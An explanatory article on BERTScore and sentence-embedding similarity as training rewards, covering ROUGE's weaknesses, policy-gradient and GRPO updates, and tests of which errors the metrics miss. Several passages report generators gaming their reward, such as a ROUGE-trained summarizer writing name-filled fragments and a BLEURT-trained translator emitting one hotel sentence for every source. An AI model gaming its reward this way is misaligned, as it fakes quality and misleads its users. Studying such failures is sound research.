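# BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity as training rewards for text generation

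## Why did researchers look for a replacement for ROUGE as a training reward?

BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity automatically measure how close a computer-generated text, such as a summary or translation, is in meaning to a *reference*, a text for the same input that a person wrote or that researchers otherwise trust. Researchers can use these measures to score thousands of outputs without paying people to read them. From 2019 on, they also used them as *rewards*, numbers that a text generator learns to increase during training. Until then, the usual rewards were ROUGE for summarization and BLEU for translation, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with its reference. Researchers looked for a replacement because, in experiments from about 2016 to 2019, training on word overlap reliably raised overlap scores but much less reliably produced text that readers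 liked.

### Likelihood training and two complaints about it

The text generators of those years wrote one word at a time. A neural network took the source text and the words written so far, and computed a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The system picked a word, appended it, and repeated the process.

The standard way to train such a network is *likelihood training*. The network receives the source $x$ and the opening words of the reference $y^*$, and training adjusts it so that the next reference word becomes more probable. Over a whole reference, the quantity to minimise is

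$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x),$$

which is small when the network gives a high probability to each reference word in turn.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) made two criticisms of this method in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and later papers repeated them almost unchanged. The first is *exposure bias*. During training, the network predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, so it always continues a correct text. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. It was not trained to do this, so errors accumulate as the text grows. The second criticism is that the training loss works word by word, while researchers judge the finished text by BLEU or ROUGE, and nothing in the formula above corresponds to either score.

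Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, pointed out that likelihood training never includes wrong outputs, so it doesn't teach the network to rank a nearly right translation above a very bad one. In summarization, an article also has many good summaries, but likelihood training pushes the network towards the exact wording of one.

Partial fixes did not help enough. One method fed the network some of its own words during training but kept the reference word as the target at each position. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the system has so far written "I took a walk", so the target for the next word is "walk" again.

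### What BLEU and ROUGE count

BLEU computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four consecutive words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes very short outputs. ROUGE is a family of scores that Lin introduced for summaries in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L, a common choice of reward, uses the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed (the longest common subsequence). Recall is the length of this list divided by the length of the reference, precision is its length divided by the length of the output, and ROUGE-L combines the two.

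*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) gives an example in which scoring by word overlap favors the wrong sentence. The reference is "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" has the same meaning but shares only one of its four words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" has a different meaning but shares "people like", which gives it a recall of 2/4, a precision of 2/5 and a ROUGE-L (with equal weight on both) of about 0.44. BLEU also ranks this sentence above the paraphrase.

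ROUGE-L can also score an inaccurate sentence too highly, as one of Lin's own examples shows. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. Lin used this example to argue for ROUGE-L, and fairly, since ROUGE-2 gives both candidates the same score. But the second candidate reverses who killed whom, and it still scores twice as high as the faithful paraphrase about cars.

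### Training on the score itself

Neither score can directly replace the likelihood loss, because a count of matching words in a finished text does not change smoothly as the network's parameters change. Ordinary training needs that smoothness to determine which small changes to the parameters will lower the loss.

*Policy gradient*, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids the difficulty by trial and error. The system samples a complete output from its own probabilities, and a program scores that output against the reference. Training then makes every word choice in the output more probable if the score is above a baseline, roughly the score the system could expect to get, and less probable if it is below. This solves both problems, since the network now trains on its own text and the reward is the same score researchers will use to judge it. The score is used only as a multiplier, so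 it need not be smooth. Ranzato and colleagues remarked that any other metric could be used just as well in place of BLEU or ROUGE, and the later similarity rewards depend on that flexibility.

Policy gradient hardly works when training starts from random parameters, because with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of ten to thirty words, the network will almost never produce a text worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with likelihood training, then used policy gradient for the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it step by step to the whole sentence. Compared with likelihood training alone, this raised ROUGE-2 on headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22 and BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

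Those gains were on the score used as the reward, and they may not extend to other scores. On the headline task, the system trained on ROUGE reached a BLEU of only 5.80, compared with 8.16 for plain likelihood training and 9.32 for a system trained on BLEU. Both scores count shared words, but improving ROUGE did not improve BLEU. In one sample, the reward-trained system wrote a headline that takes nearly all of its words from the article but changes the meaning. The article reports a warning that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical measures, while the headline states as a fact that "greece does not take radical measures".

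*TensorBLEU* (2025) still makes the argument for this kind of training and offers a faster way to compute BLEU during it. But a 2016 test with human raters was discouraging. Wu and colleagues trained an English-to-French system by likelihood, then refined it with a reward close to BLEU, adapted to single sentences. For an ensemble of eight models, the refinement raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it. The raters could tell better translations from worse ones, since they gave human translations an average of 4.82 and those from an older type of system 3.87.

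Wu and colleagues suggested that the reasons might include the small sample, the small gain in BLEU, and a mismatch between BLEU and quality as people perceive it. They still left the step out of their experiments on Google's production data because it was unclear whether it improved the translations or only the metric.

### A summarizer trained on ROUGE

The reward had done no visible harm in translation. Summaries are longer and more can go wrong, as Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They used about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a reference summary of about fifty words. They first trained a network by likelihood, then continued training in two ways. One version used only a ROUGE-L reward, with the score of the model's own most probable output as the baseline. The other used a *mixed loss*, a weighted sum of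 the reward objective and the likelihood loss.

For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it was written and how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

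The version with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L was by far the least readable, and also the least relevant. Its summaries typically had a run of short, truncated sentences towards the end. One summary of a motor-racing report contains the passage "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." before ending in single words. Its ROUGE-1 is 50.00, against 41.58 for the likelihood version's summary of the same report. The reward permits this because a fragment that contains the right names adds matches, and ROUGE-L does not require complete sentences. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

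To keep the text readable, the researchers combined the ROUGE reward with the likelihood loss, which measures how plausible each word is after the words before it and so is much closer to readability than a count of overlap. The reward objective had a weight of 0.9984, which partly compensates for a difference in scale between the two losses. The model trained on the mixed loss scored highest on both human ratings. It beat plain likelihood training by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, so the reward helped, but far less than the rise in ROUGE would suggest.

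However, a readable summary can still be false, and nobody rated the summaries for accuracy. In the racing report, Hamilton had out-qualified Rosberg and finished ahead of him all season, while Button never started the race. The summary from the model trained on the reward alone credits Button with Hamilton's results. The mixed-loss summary is tidier, but it falsely describes Button as somebody's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

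### How well ROUGE picks out a good summary

The problem with fragments might have been specific to one system. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) examined ROUGE itself, using human ratings of 2,500 summaries. These included the reference summary and the outputs of four systems for each of 500 news articles. Two of the systems were from Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated each summary.

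Böhm and colleagues argued that ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly reliably when averaged over many articles, but is weak at telling a good summary from a poor one for the same article. Policy gradient training depends on that second ability, and the use of ROUGE in evaluation had hidden the difference. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues then called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two of the five summaries for its article. By this definition, 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L would have picked as good were good.

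They also trained a replacement, a small network that predicts human ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference. When they used it instead of ROUGE-L as the reward for an existing summarizer, ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2 and the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. That comparison covers only 20 articles and three raters, but the difference is statistically significant. In a separate test of three systems that copy sentences out of the article, the ranking by human rating was the reverse of the ranking by ROUGE-1. The system with the highest ROUGE wrote the longest summaries and sometimes repeated a sentence. Longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE scores in this length range, and readers disliked the repetition.

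### The case for rewarding similarity of meaning

Learning a reward from ratings requires collecting those ratings, and Zhang and colleagues pointed out that measures learned this way may also transfer poorly to new kinds of text. Rewarding similarity of meaning seemed easier because it required only the references that researchers already had.

*Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) raises three objections to BLEU as a training reward. First, BLEU punishes a synonym as heavily as a mistake, so a correct translation in different words scores badly. Second, it gives no partial credit. A system that moves from a wrong word to a nearly right one gets no extra reward until it produces the exact word in the reference, so it cannot improve in small steps. Third, many different candidates get the same score because they share the same number of words with the reference. Ties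 matter more in training than in evaluation, because a model learns from differences between scores and has nothing to learn from when all the sampled outputs score the same. A measure with continuous values would separate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019), the first paper to train a summarizer on BERTScore, makes a similar criticism of ROUGE.

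*Embeddings* made such a measure possible. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar uses get vectors pointing in similar directions. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector. A *contextual embedding* also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". BERT, the network behind BERTScore, learned to produce contextual embeddings by filling in hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text. BERTScore compares two texts by matching each word or word fragment to its most similar counterpart in the other text. A *sentence embedding* condenses a whole text into a single vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Wieting and colleagues trained their sentence embeddings on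 nearly 17 million pairs of paraphrases so that texts with the same meaning would get similar vectors.

Böhm and colleagues included two cosine similarities between whole-text vectors in their comparison with human ratings. The rank correlations were 0.33 with vectors from InferSent, a sentence-embedding network, and 0.31 with vectors from BERT, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for one variant of BLEU. The BERT cosine was correct for 44% of the summaries it classified as good. On these figures, whole-text cosines matched human ratings only slightly better than the word counts they were meant to replace. The comparison did not include BERTScore's piece-by-piece matching, which might have done better.

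## How does embedding similarity become a training signal, and what does it pay for?

Because BERTScore compares texts token by token, we can trace a one-word change through the calculation and work out by hand how much it moves the score and what a generator learns from that.

### BERTScore step by step

To compare a reference $r$ with an output $y$, BERTScore first splits both into *word pieces*. Common words stay whole, while a rare word, such as an unusual surname, becomes several shorter strings that were common in the network's training text. A pretrained network then processes each text separately and assigns every piece a contextual embedding. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT. They scale each embedding vector to length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is their inner product.

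The program computes the cosine for every pair of one reference piece and one output piece. For each piece of the reference it keeps the highest cosine with any piece of the output, and the average of these maxima is the recall $R$. Precision $P$ is the same calculation starting from the output. With $m$ pieces in the reference and $n$ in the output,

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, \mathbf{r}_i^\top \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, \mathbf{r}_i^\top \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

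Zhang and colleagues found $F$ the most reliable of the three across settings, and it is the usual choice of reward.

This matching is *greedy*, meaning each piece is matched to the most similar piece in the other text, regardless of the other matches. Two pieces can have the same match, and the matches need not run in the same order in both texts. Word order affects the score only through the embeddings, which change with the surrounding words.

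Suppose the reference is "the court upheld the ban" and the output is "the court rejected the ban". The cosines here are illustrative, not measured. The four shared words get 0.98 instead of 1, because one word in their surroundings has changed. "Upheld" and "rejected" get 0.80, since both are things a court does to a ban and a network that learns from context gives such words similar vectors. Recall is then

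$$\frac{4 \times 0.98 + 0.80}{5} = 0.944.$$

Precision is the same, so $F$ is also 0.944.

The output contradicts the reference but scores only 0.056 below a perfect score. ROUGE-L penalizes it more, giving this pair 0.80. A faithful paraphrase scores higher than the false sentence only if its best matches average more than 0.944. The penalty for a single error is even smaller in longer texts. In a fifty-word summary, replacing a match of 0.98 with one of 0.80 lowers the average by less than 0.004. Real cosines vary with the network and the sentence, and researchers have measured how often actual scores miss such errors.

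Zhang and colleagues describe two optional adjustments, one of which gives rare words more weight. The weight of a piece is its *inverse document frequency*, $-\log$ of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "the" counts for little. If each "the" in the example had a weight of 0.1 and the other three words a weight of 1, the score would fall from 0.944 to 0.924. In their tests, the weighting clearly helped with image captions and made little difference in translation. Li and colleagues, who used BERTScore as a reward for training summarizers in 2019, left out the weighting, partly because the published method computes the weights from the test data. In their reward, "the" therefore counts as much as the verb.

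The other adjustment makes the scores easier to read. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues score a million pairs of unrelated sentences, take the average $b$, and replace each score $F$ with $(F-b)/(1-b)$. With an illustrative $b$ of 0.85, the court example drops from 0.944 to 0.63. The lower score looks more like a warning, but the ranking of outputs doesn't change because the same linear formula applies to all of them.

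### One vector for the whole text

Sentence-embedding similarity needs only a function $g$ that turns a text into a vector:

$$\text{sim}(y, r) = \frac{g(y)^\top g(r)}{\lVert g(y)\rVert \, \lVert g(r)\rVert}.$$

Everything depends on $g$. Wieting and colleagues used about the simplest one possible, which gives each word fragment a fixed vector of 300 numbers and averages them. For each pair of paraphrases $(s, s')$ in their training data, the loss was

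$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \text{sim}(s,s') + \text{sim}(s,t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the most similar sentence to $s$ among a large batch of other sentences. The loss reaches zero once the paraphrase is closer to $s$ than $t$ is, by a margin $\delta$.

An average ignores order, so two sentences made of the same fragments have a cosine of 1 whoever does what to whom. It also ignores repetition. An output that says everything twice has the same average as one that says it once, and Wieting and colleagues did find in early experiments that the translator could learn to write long sentences with repeated words. They therefore multiplied the cosine by a length penalty:

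$$\text{SIMILE}(y,r) = \left(e^{\,1-\max(|r|,|y|)/\min(|r|,|y|)}\right)^{0.25} \text{sim}(y,r).$$

An output twice as long as its reference, or half as long, keeps about 78% of its cosine.

Later systems mostly take $g$ from a network of the BERT family. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed that simply averaging BERT's output vectors works badly. Over seven test sets, the cosines between these averages had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of sentence similarity, below the 0.61 of older vectors that ignore context. This may partly explain why the BERT cosine in Böhm and colleagues' comparison did so little better than ROUGE. Reimers and Gurevych then trained the network further on a million sentence pairs that people had labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the correlation rose to 0.75. The training objective was for a small classifier to predict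 each pair's label from the two vectors and their difference, so it did not directly require contradictory pairs to have a low cosine.

Sentence-BERT is a *bi-encoder*, which means the network processes each text separately and the resulting vectors are then compared. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) describes a *cross-encoder* as joining the two texts with a separator and processing them in one pass, so each word of one text can influence how the network represents the other. Reimers and Gurevych built Sentence-BERT for speed. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder about 50 million passes and 65 hours, while Sentence-BERT takes roughly five seconds.

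The bi-encoder is somewhat less accurate than the cross-encoder. On a standard similarity test, the cross-encoder reached a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings and the bi-encoder 0.85. The gap was wider, 0.57 against 0.51, on arguments about a topic absent from training. Reimers and Gurevych explain that a cross-encoder can compare two sentences word by word, whereas a bi-encoder must place each sentence correctly in the vector space without access to the other. BERTScore's method lies between the two, since it encodes the texts separately but compares them token by token.

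Speed is a much weaker reason to prefer a bi-encoder for a training reward than for search. To score eight outputs against one reference, a cross-encoder needs eight passes and a bi-encoder needs nine, because it encodes the reference separately. The stronger reason to prefer cosine similarity is that a cross-encoder needs labeled examples of the judgment it will make. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) built such a scorer, PrefBERT, from 19,000 pairs of a reference and an answer with human-style ratings from 1 to 5. What PrefBERT rewards depends on those ratings, so it is closer to a learned judge than to a similarity measure.

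### From a score to an update

The simplest way to train on any of these scores is *self-critical training*, the form of policy gradient that Paulus and colleagues used with ROUGE-L. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, developed it for systems that describe pictures. For each source $x$, it compares a random sample $y$ with the greedy output $y^g$, which takes the most probable word at every step. Write $s(y,r)$ for the score of $y$ against the reference. The loss is

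$$L = -\big(s(y,r) - s(y^g,r)\big)\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

If the sample scores 0.92 and the greedy output 0.90, the factor in front is only 0.02, so the update is small.

The greedy score is a baseline, and subtracting it does not change what the system learns on average. For any number $b$ that does not depend on the sample,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p(y)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla p(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

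because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline only reduces the noise in each update. Rennie and colleagues chose the greedy output because it is also what the finished system would write, so a sample gets a positive weight only if it improves on current performance.

Li and colleagues (2019) put BERTScore's $F$ into this loss, alone and in mixed losses with ROUGE or likelihood. For news articles, they kept the mixing weight of 0.9984 that Paulus and colleagues had used with ROUGE. That weight may balance the losses differently with BERTScore. If BERTScore varies less than ROUGE between a sample and the greedy output, the likelihood loss has relatively more influence. Baseline rescaling also affects this balance. With $b = 0.85$, it turns the difference of 0.02 into 0.13, which gives the reward more influence relative to the likelihood loss.

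*Minimum risk training* compares a whole list of candidates at once. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, introduced it for neural translators. For a list $C$ of candidate translations, each with a cost $c(y,r)$ that is low when the translation is good, training minimises the expected cost

$$\sum_{y \in C} \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in C} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}\; c(y,r).$$

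The fraction is the candidate's share of the probability within the list, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares concentrate on the most probable candidates. In an example from Shen and colleagues, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. The expected loss is −0.50 when their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and falls to −0.83 when they are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Differentiating the formula shows that training raises a candidate's probability when its loss is below the list's weighted average, so that average acts as the baseline.

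Wieting and colleagues used this objective with a cost of $1 - \text{SIMILE}$, the eight most probable translations as the list, and a likelihood loss weighted between 0.2 and 0.4. They included the likelihood loss because their similarity measure captures little about fluency. They left the reference out of the list, whereas Shen and colleagues included it. A reference in the list always has the lowest cost, so including it partly restores the pressure to match one exact wording, which similarity rewards were meant to reduce.

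Both methods use the score only as a number. BERTScore also lets training use the slope of the score, because its formula is smooth in the embeddings and the only break comes when the translator chooses a word. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) removes that break by replacing the chosen word at each position with a *soft prediction*, the average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary weighted by the translator's probabilities. If the translator gives "upheld" a probability of 0.6 and "rejected" 0.4, BERT receives a vector 60% of the way from "rejected" to "upheld". Ordinary training can then follow the slope of $F$ back into the translator, and every word in the vocabulary gets a signal, including words the translator would never have sampled. The translator must share BERT's vocabulary, however. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues also fed it the preceding words of the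 reference during this stage, so it still was not trained on its own text.

### Nearly equal scores under GRPO

Training for large language models often uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The system samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt. Each output gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

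$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}.$$

Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a word choice divided by its probability when the system sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change that probability much in one step. The last term penalizes drift from an earlier version of the network, usually the one this training started from. The group mean serves as the baseline, replacing the second large network that earlier methods needed to estimate one.

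GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters a great deal for similarity rewards. Suppose four outputs score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. Their mean is 0.915 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages. (Programs that divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation get ±1.16 and ±0.39 in both cases.) The first group would have produced tiny updates under self-critical training, but under GRPO it counts as much as any other group.

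*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, states that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Baseline rescaling therefore has no effect on GRPO, except through the small constant that programs often add to the denominator. The paper also covers a group in which one output scores a single step higher than the others, which all tie. In a group of eight, the higher-scoring output gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values as if one had fully succeeded and seven had failed.

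Stretching small differences in reward is useful if they reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise, and the division enlarges both. When the outputs are close in quality, training mostly amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum error of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. The 2025 paper also tested training without the division. With a learned reward model that gives continuous scores, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of exactly 0 or 1.

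That experiment used no similarity reward, but the same problem could arise with BERTScore, whose values are continuous and fall in a narrow band. Li, Chang and colleagues, who trained with BERTScore and groups of four, give an example in which it assigns similar scores to a clearly better and a clearly worse answer. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a variant of GRPO such as Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods and traces their differences to how each treats the standard deviation.

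### What a system writes to maximise the score

The training program has the reference, but the generator does not. When it writes, it has only the source, and many different references would be plausible for that source. Let $q(r \mid x)$ be the probability that a person would write reference $r$ for source $x$. The quantity that an output can be good at is its average similarity to all of them,

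$$S(y) = \sum_r q(r \mid x)\, s(y,r),$$

and the expected reward of a generator that writes $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$ is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, S(y).$$

This is a weighted average of the values $S(y)$, so it is highest when all the probability is on the output with the largest $S(y)$. Likelihood training instead reaches its optimum when the generator writes each possible reference as often as people do. A pure similarity reward removes that variety and favors a single output near the middle of the plausible references.

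With sentence embeddings, "the middle" has an exact meaning. If every vector has length 1,

$$S(y) = g(y)^\top \sum_r q(r \mid x)\, g(r),$$

so the best output is the one whose vector points most nearly in the direction of the average reference vector. BERTScore does not simplify in this way, because of the maxima in its formula, but the best output is still the one with the highest average score. Some systems skip the training and choose among finished candidates by an estimate of $S(y)$.

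$S(y)$ depends on the source $x$ only through the references that people would write for it. A statement that resembles what references usually say therefore gets some reward even if it is false. If references usually leave out a true statement, including it gets no reward for being true and may lower precision.

In the extreme case, the model's output no longer depends on the source. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise translation models for several scores, including BLEURT, a BERT-based network trained to predict human ratings of translations. The English-to-German model trained on BLEURT eventually produced near-identical sentences praising a hotel, whatever the source. One of them scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". A text that scores highly against every reference has a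 high $S(y)$ for every source, so a model can earn a high reward without translating. Training on BERTScore did not collapse in the same experiments. BERTScore depends on matches with individual pieces of the reference, which probably makes such a universal text much harder to find, though it does not remove the preference for the middle.

### A name, a generic phrase or nothing

A small example shows how that preference affects facts. Suppose a sentence should say who resigned, the reference gives a name, and the generator is unsure which name is right. It can write a specific name, write "a senior minister", or leave the person out. The following scores are again illustrative: 0.95 for the right name, 0.85 for a wrong one, 0.90 for the generic phrase and 0.84 for the omission. If the name has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

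$$0.95\,p + 0.85\,(1-p) = 0.85 + 0.10\,p.$$

| Chance that the name is right | Name | Generic phrase | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The generic phrase earns a higher expected reward whenever the name is less than 50% likely to be right. A careful writer might make the same choice, and in this case the similarity reward is better than word overlap. ROUGE gives a wrong name and an equally long generic phrase the same score because neither matches, so guessing a name can only help. The similarity reward gives the generic phrase partial credit, so it scores better on average than a wild guess.

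In the last row, a name that is certainly wrong still scores higher than no name. Most readers would prefer leaving it out, since an omission leaves them uninformed but a wrong name misinforms them. If the generator has no suitable generic phrase, or rarely samples one, the reward pushes it to fill the gap with something of the right kind. The same would apply to a wrong date or amount wherever it resembles the right one more than the surrounding words do.

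The 50% threshold comes from the chosen numbers. In general, the name is worth writing when

$$p > \frac{s_{\text{generic}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If a wrong name scored only 0.70, the threshold would rise to 80%, so a scorer that separates names more sharply should produce more caution. GRPO weakens this effect. When a group's outputs differ only in whether they give the name or the generic phrase, dividing by the spread removes the size of the gap between the two scores and leaves only its sign. The name then gains on average whenever it is right more than half the time, however low a wrong name scores. If the name is right 60% of the time and a wrong name scores 0.70, the name's expected score is 0.85, below the generic phrase's 0.90, but GRPO still favors the name.

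The example mainly assumes that the generator is uncertain about the name. When a news article states the name plainly, a competent summarizer can copy it, so $p$ is close to 1 and the specific name scores higher. The argument is stronger for facts that the source leaves open or the system can't reliably identify, and for open-ended questions with many acceptable answers. The example also assumes that every plausible reference contains a name. If some references say "a senior minister", the generic phrase scores higher than it does in the table.

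The order of the scores is also an assumption. A wrong name can score higher than no name because recall matches each token of the reference name to the most similar token in the output, and another person's name is usually more similar than an unrelated word. Precision is computed only over the tokens in the output, so leaving out a doubtful name can raise it, and a reward based on precision alone might favor doing so. The example also treats the rest of the sentence as fixed, but changing one word shifts the contextual embeddings of its neighbors.

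Finally, training may stop far short of the maximum. The generator starts from likelihood training, learns only from outputs it happens to sample, and often has a mixed loss or a drift penalty that limits how much it changes. When the objective is expected similarity minus $\beta$ times the drift penalty, the best generator multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{S(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and a name that is 30% likely to be right, the generic phrase's expected similarity is 0.02 higher than the name's, so its odds against the name rise by a factor of about 1.65. A generator that first wrote the name four times as often as the generic phrase would still write it about 2.4 times as often. GRPO's division greatly weakens the penalty's effect, because it turns gaps of a few hundredths into advantages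 of around 1 while $\beta$ stays the same.

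## Which errors do the scores overlook?

The cosines in the court and resignation examples were invented. To test real scores, researchers insert a known error into a correct text and check whether the score falls. These tests involve no training, so they examine the score separately from the generator and the learning method. BERTScore nearly always falls when the error is the only difference between the two texts. But when the correct text is also worded differently from the reference, BERTScore often ranks a false text above it. Handling different wording was the main reason for wanting a similarity reward.

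### One error and no other difference

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests metrics on about 31,000 examples built from sentences in ten languages. Each example contains a machine translation into English, a copy of it with one deliberate change, and a human translation that serves as the reference. The 35 kinds of change range from a missing full stop to a reversal of meaning. In one copy, a Chinese consulate opens in 1997 instead of 1979, and in another, John Oliver replaces Stephen Colbert. A metric passes if it gives the unchanged machine translation the higher score.

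BERTScore passed in 98.1% of cases, compared with 78.7% for BLEU and 66.6% for ROUGE-2. It did equally well on the changes Karpinska and colleagues classed as critical, including negations, antonyms, and wrong names and numbers.

However, the penalties for some of these errors are very small. Karpinska and colleagues expressed each fall in BERTScore as a fraction of the fall caused by deleting the whole translation. The fraction was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, and 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case. Losing the capitals barely affects a reader, yet BERTScore penalizes it over seven times as heavily as a wrong number. Self-critical training would therefore only weakly discourage a generator from writing wrong numbers.

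Grammatical errors also lower BERTScore only slightly. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, used essays by non-native speakers of English that several annotators had corrected independently. They took one annotator's corrected sentence as the reference and scored another annotator's version against it, both fully corrected and with some errors left in. Leaving in one error lowered the average score from 0.850 to 0.841. Average scores fall as sentences contain more errors, as Hanna and Bojar report, but the error-free versions of those sentences also score lower, because sentences with many errors are harder to correct consistently. The gap between the faulty and error-free versions is 0.009 with one error, 0.019 with three and 0.009 with five, so it does not grow steadily with the number of errors.

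### A true paraphrase and a false near-copy

A generator's samples during training differ in both wording and accuracy, so a useful reward must rank a correct text above a false one even when the false one is worded more like the reference. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tested this using a paraphrase of each reference and a copy of the reference with one kind of error. Some paraphrases came from sentence pairs that people had judged equivalent, and others from translating the reference into German and back.

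Chen and Eger introduced many kinds of errors into copies of sentences. In some, they added or removed a negation, replaced one name with another of the same gender, changed numbers to random ones, or swapped pronouns. In others, they replaced a noun, verb or adjective with a random word of the same class, added a noun, or dropped up to about a fifth of the words. They also made three changes that affected only fluency: shuffling the word order, misspelling a word, and making a verb disagree with its subject.

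BERTScore ranked the paraphrase above the text with the error in 65.3% of translation cases and 59.8% of summarization cases, where guessing would give 50%. Without the three fluency changes, those figures fall to 60.9% and 57.4%. ROUGE did far worse, at 34.3% for translation and 18.5% for summarization with all changes included. In translation, wrong names, numbers and pronouns were especially hard for most of the established metrics to detect, with accuracies of roughly 29% to 70%. Omitted words, added words and shuffled order were easier.

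In one reference sentence, President George W. Bush says he believes in markets but has called for voluntary action. A faithful paraphrase scores 0.980, while a copy that changes "he" to "she" scores 0.982. As in the court example, the paraphrase scores lower because it loses a little on many words, while the false copy loses a little on only one or two.

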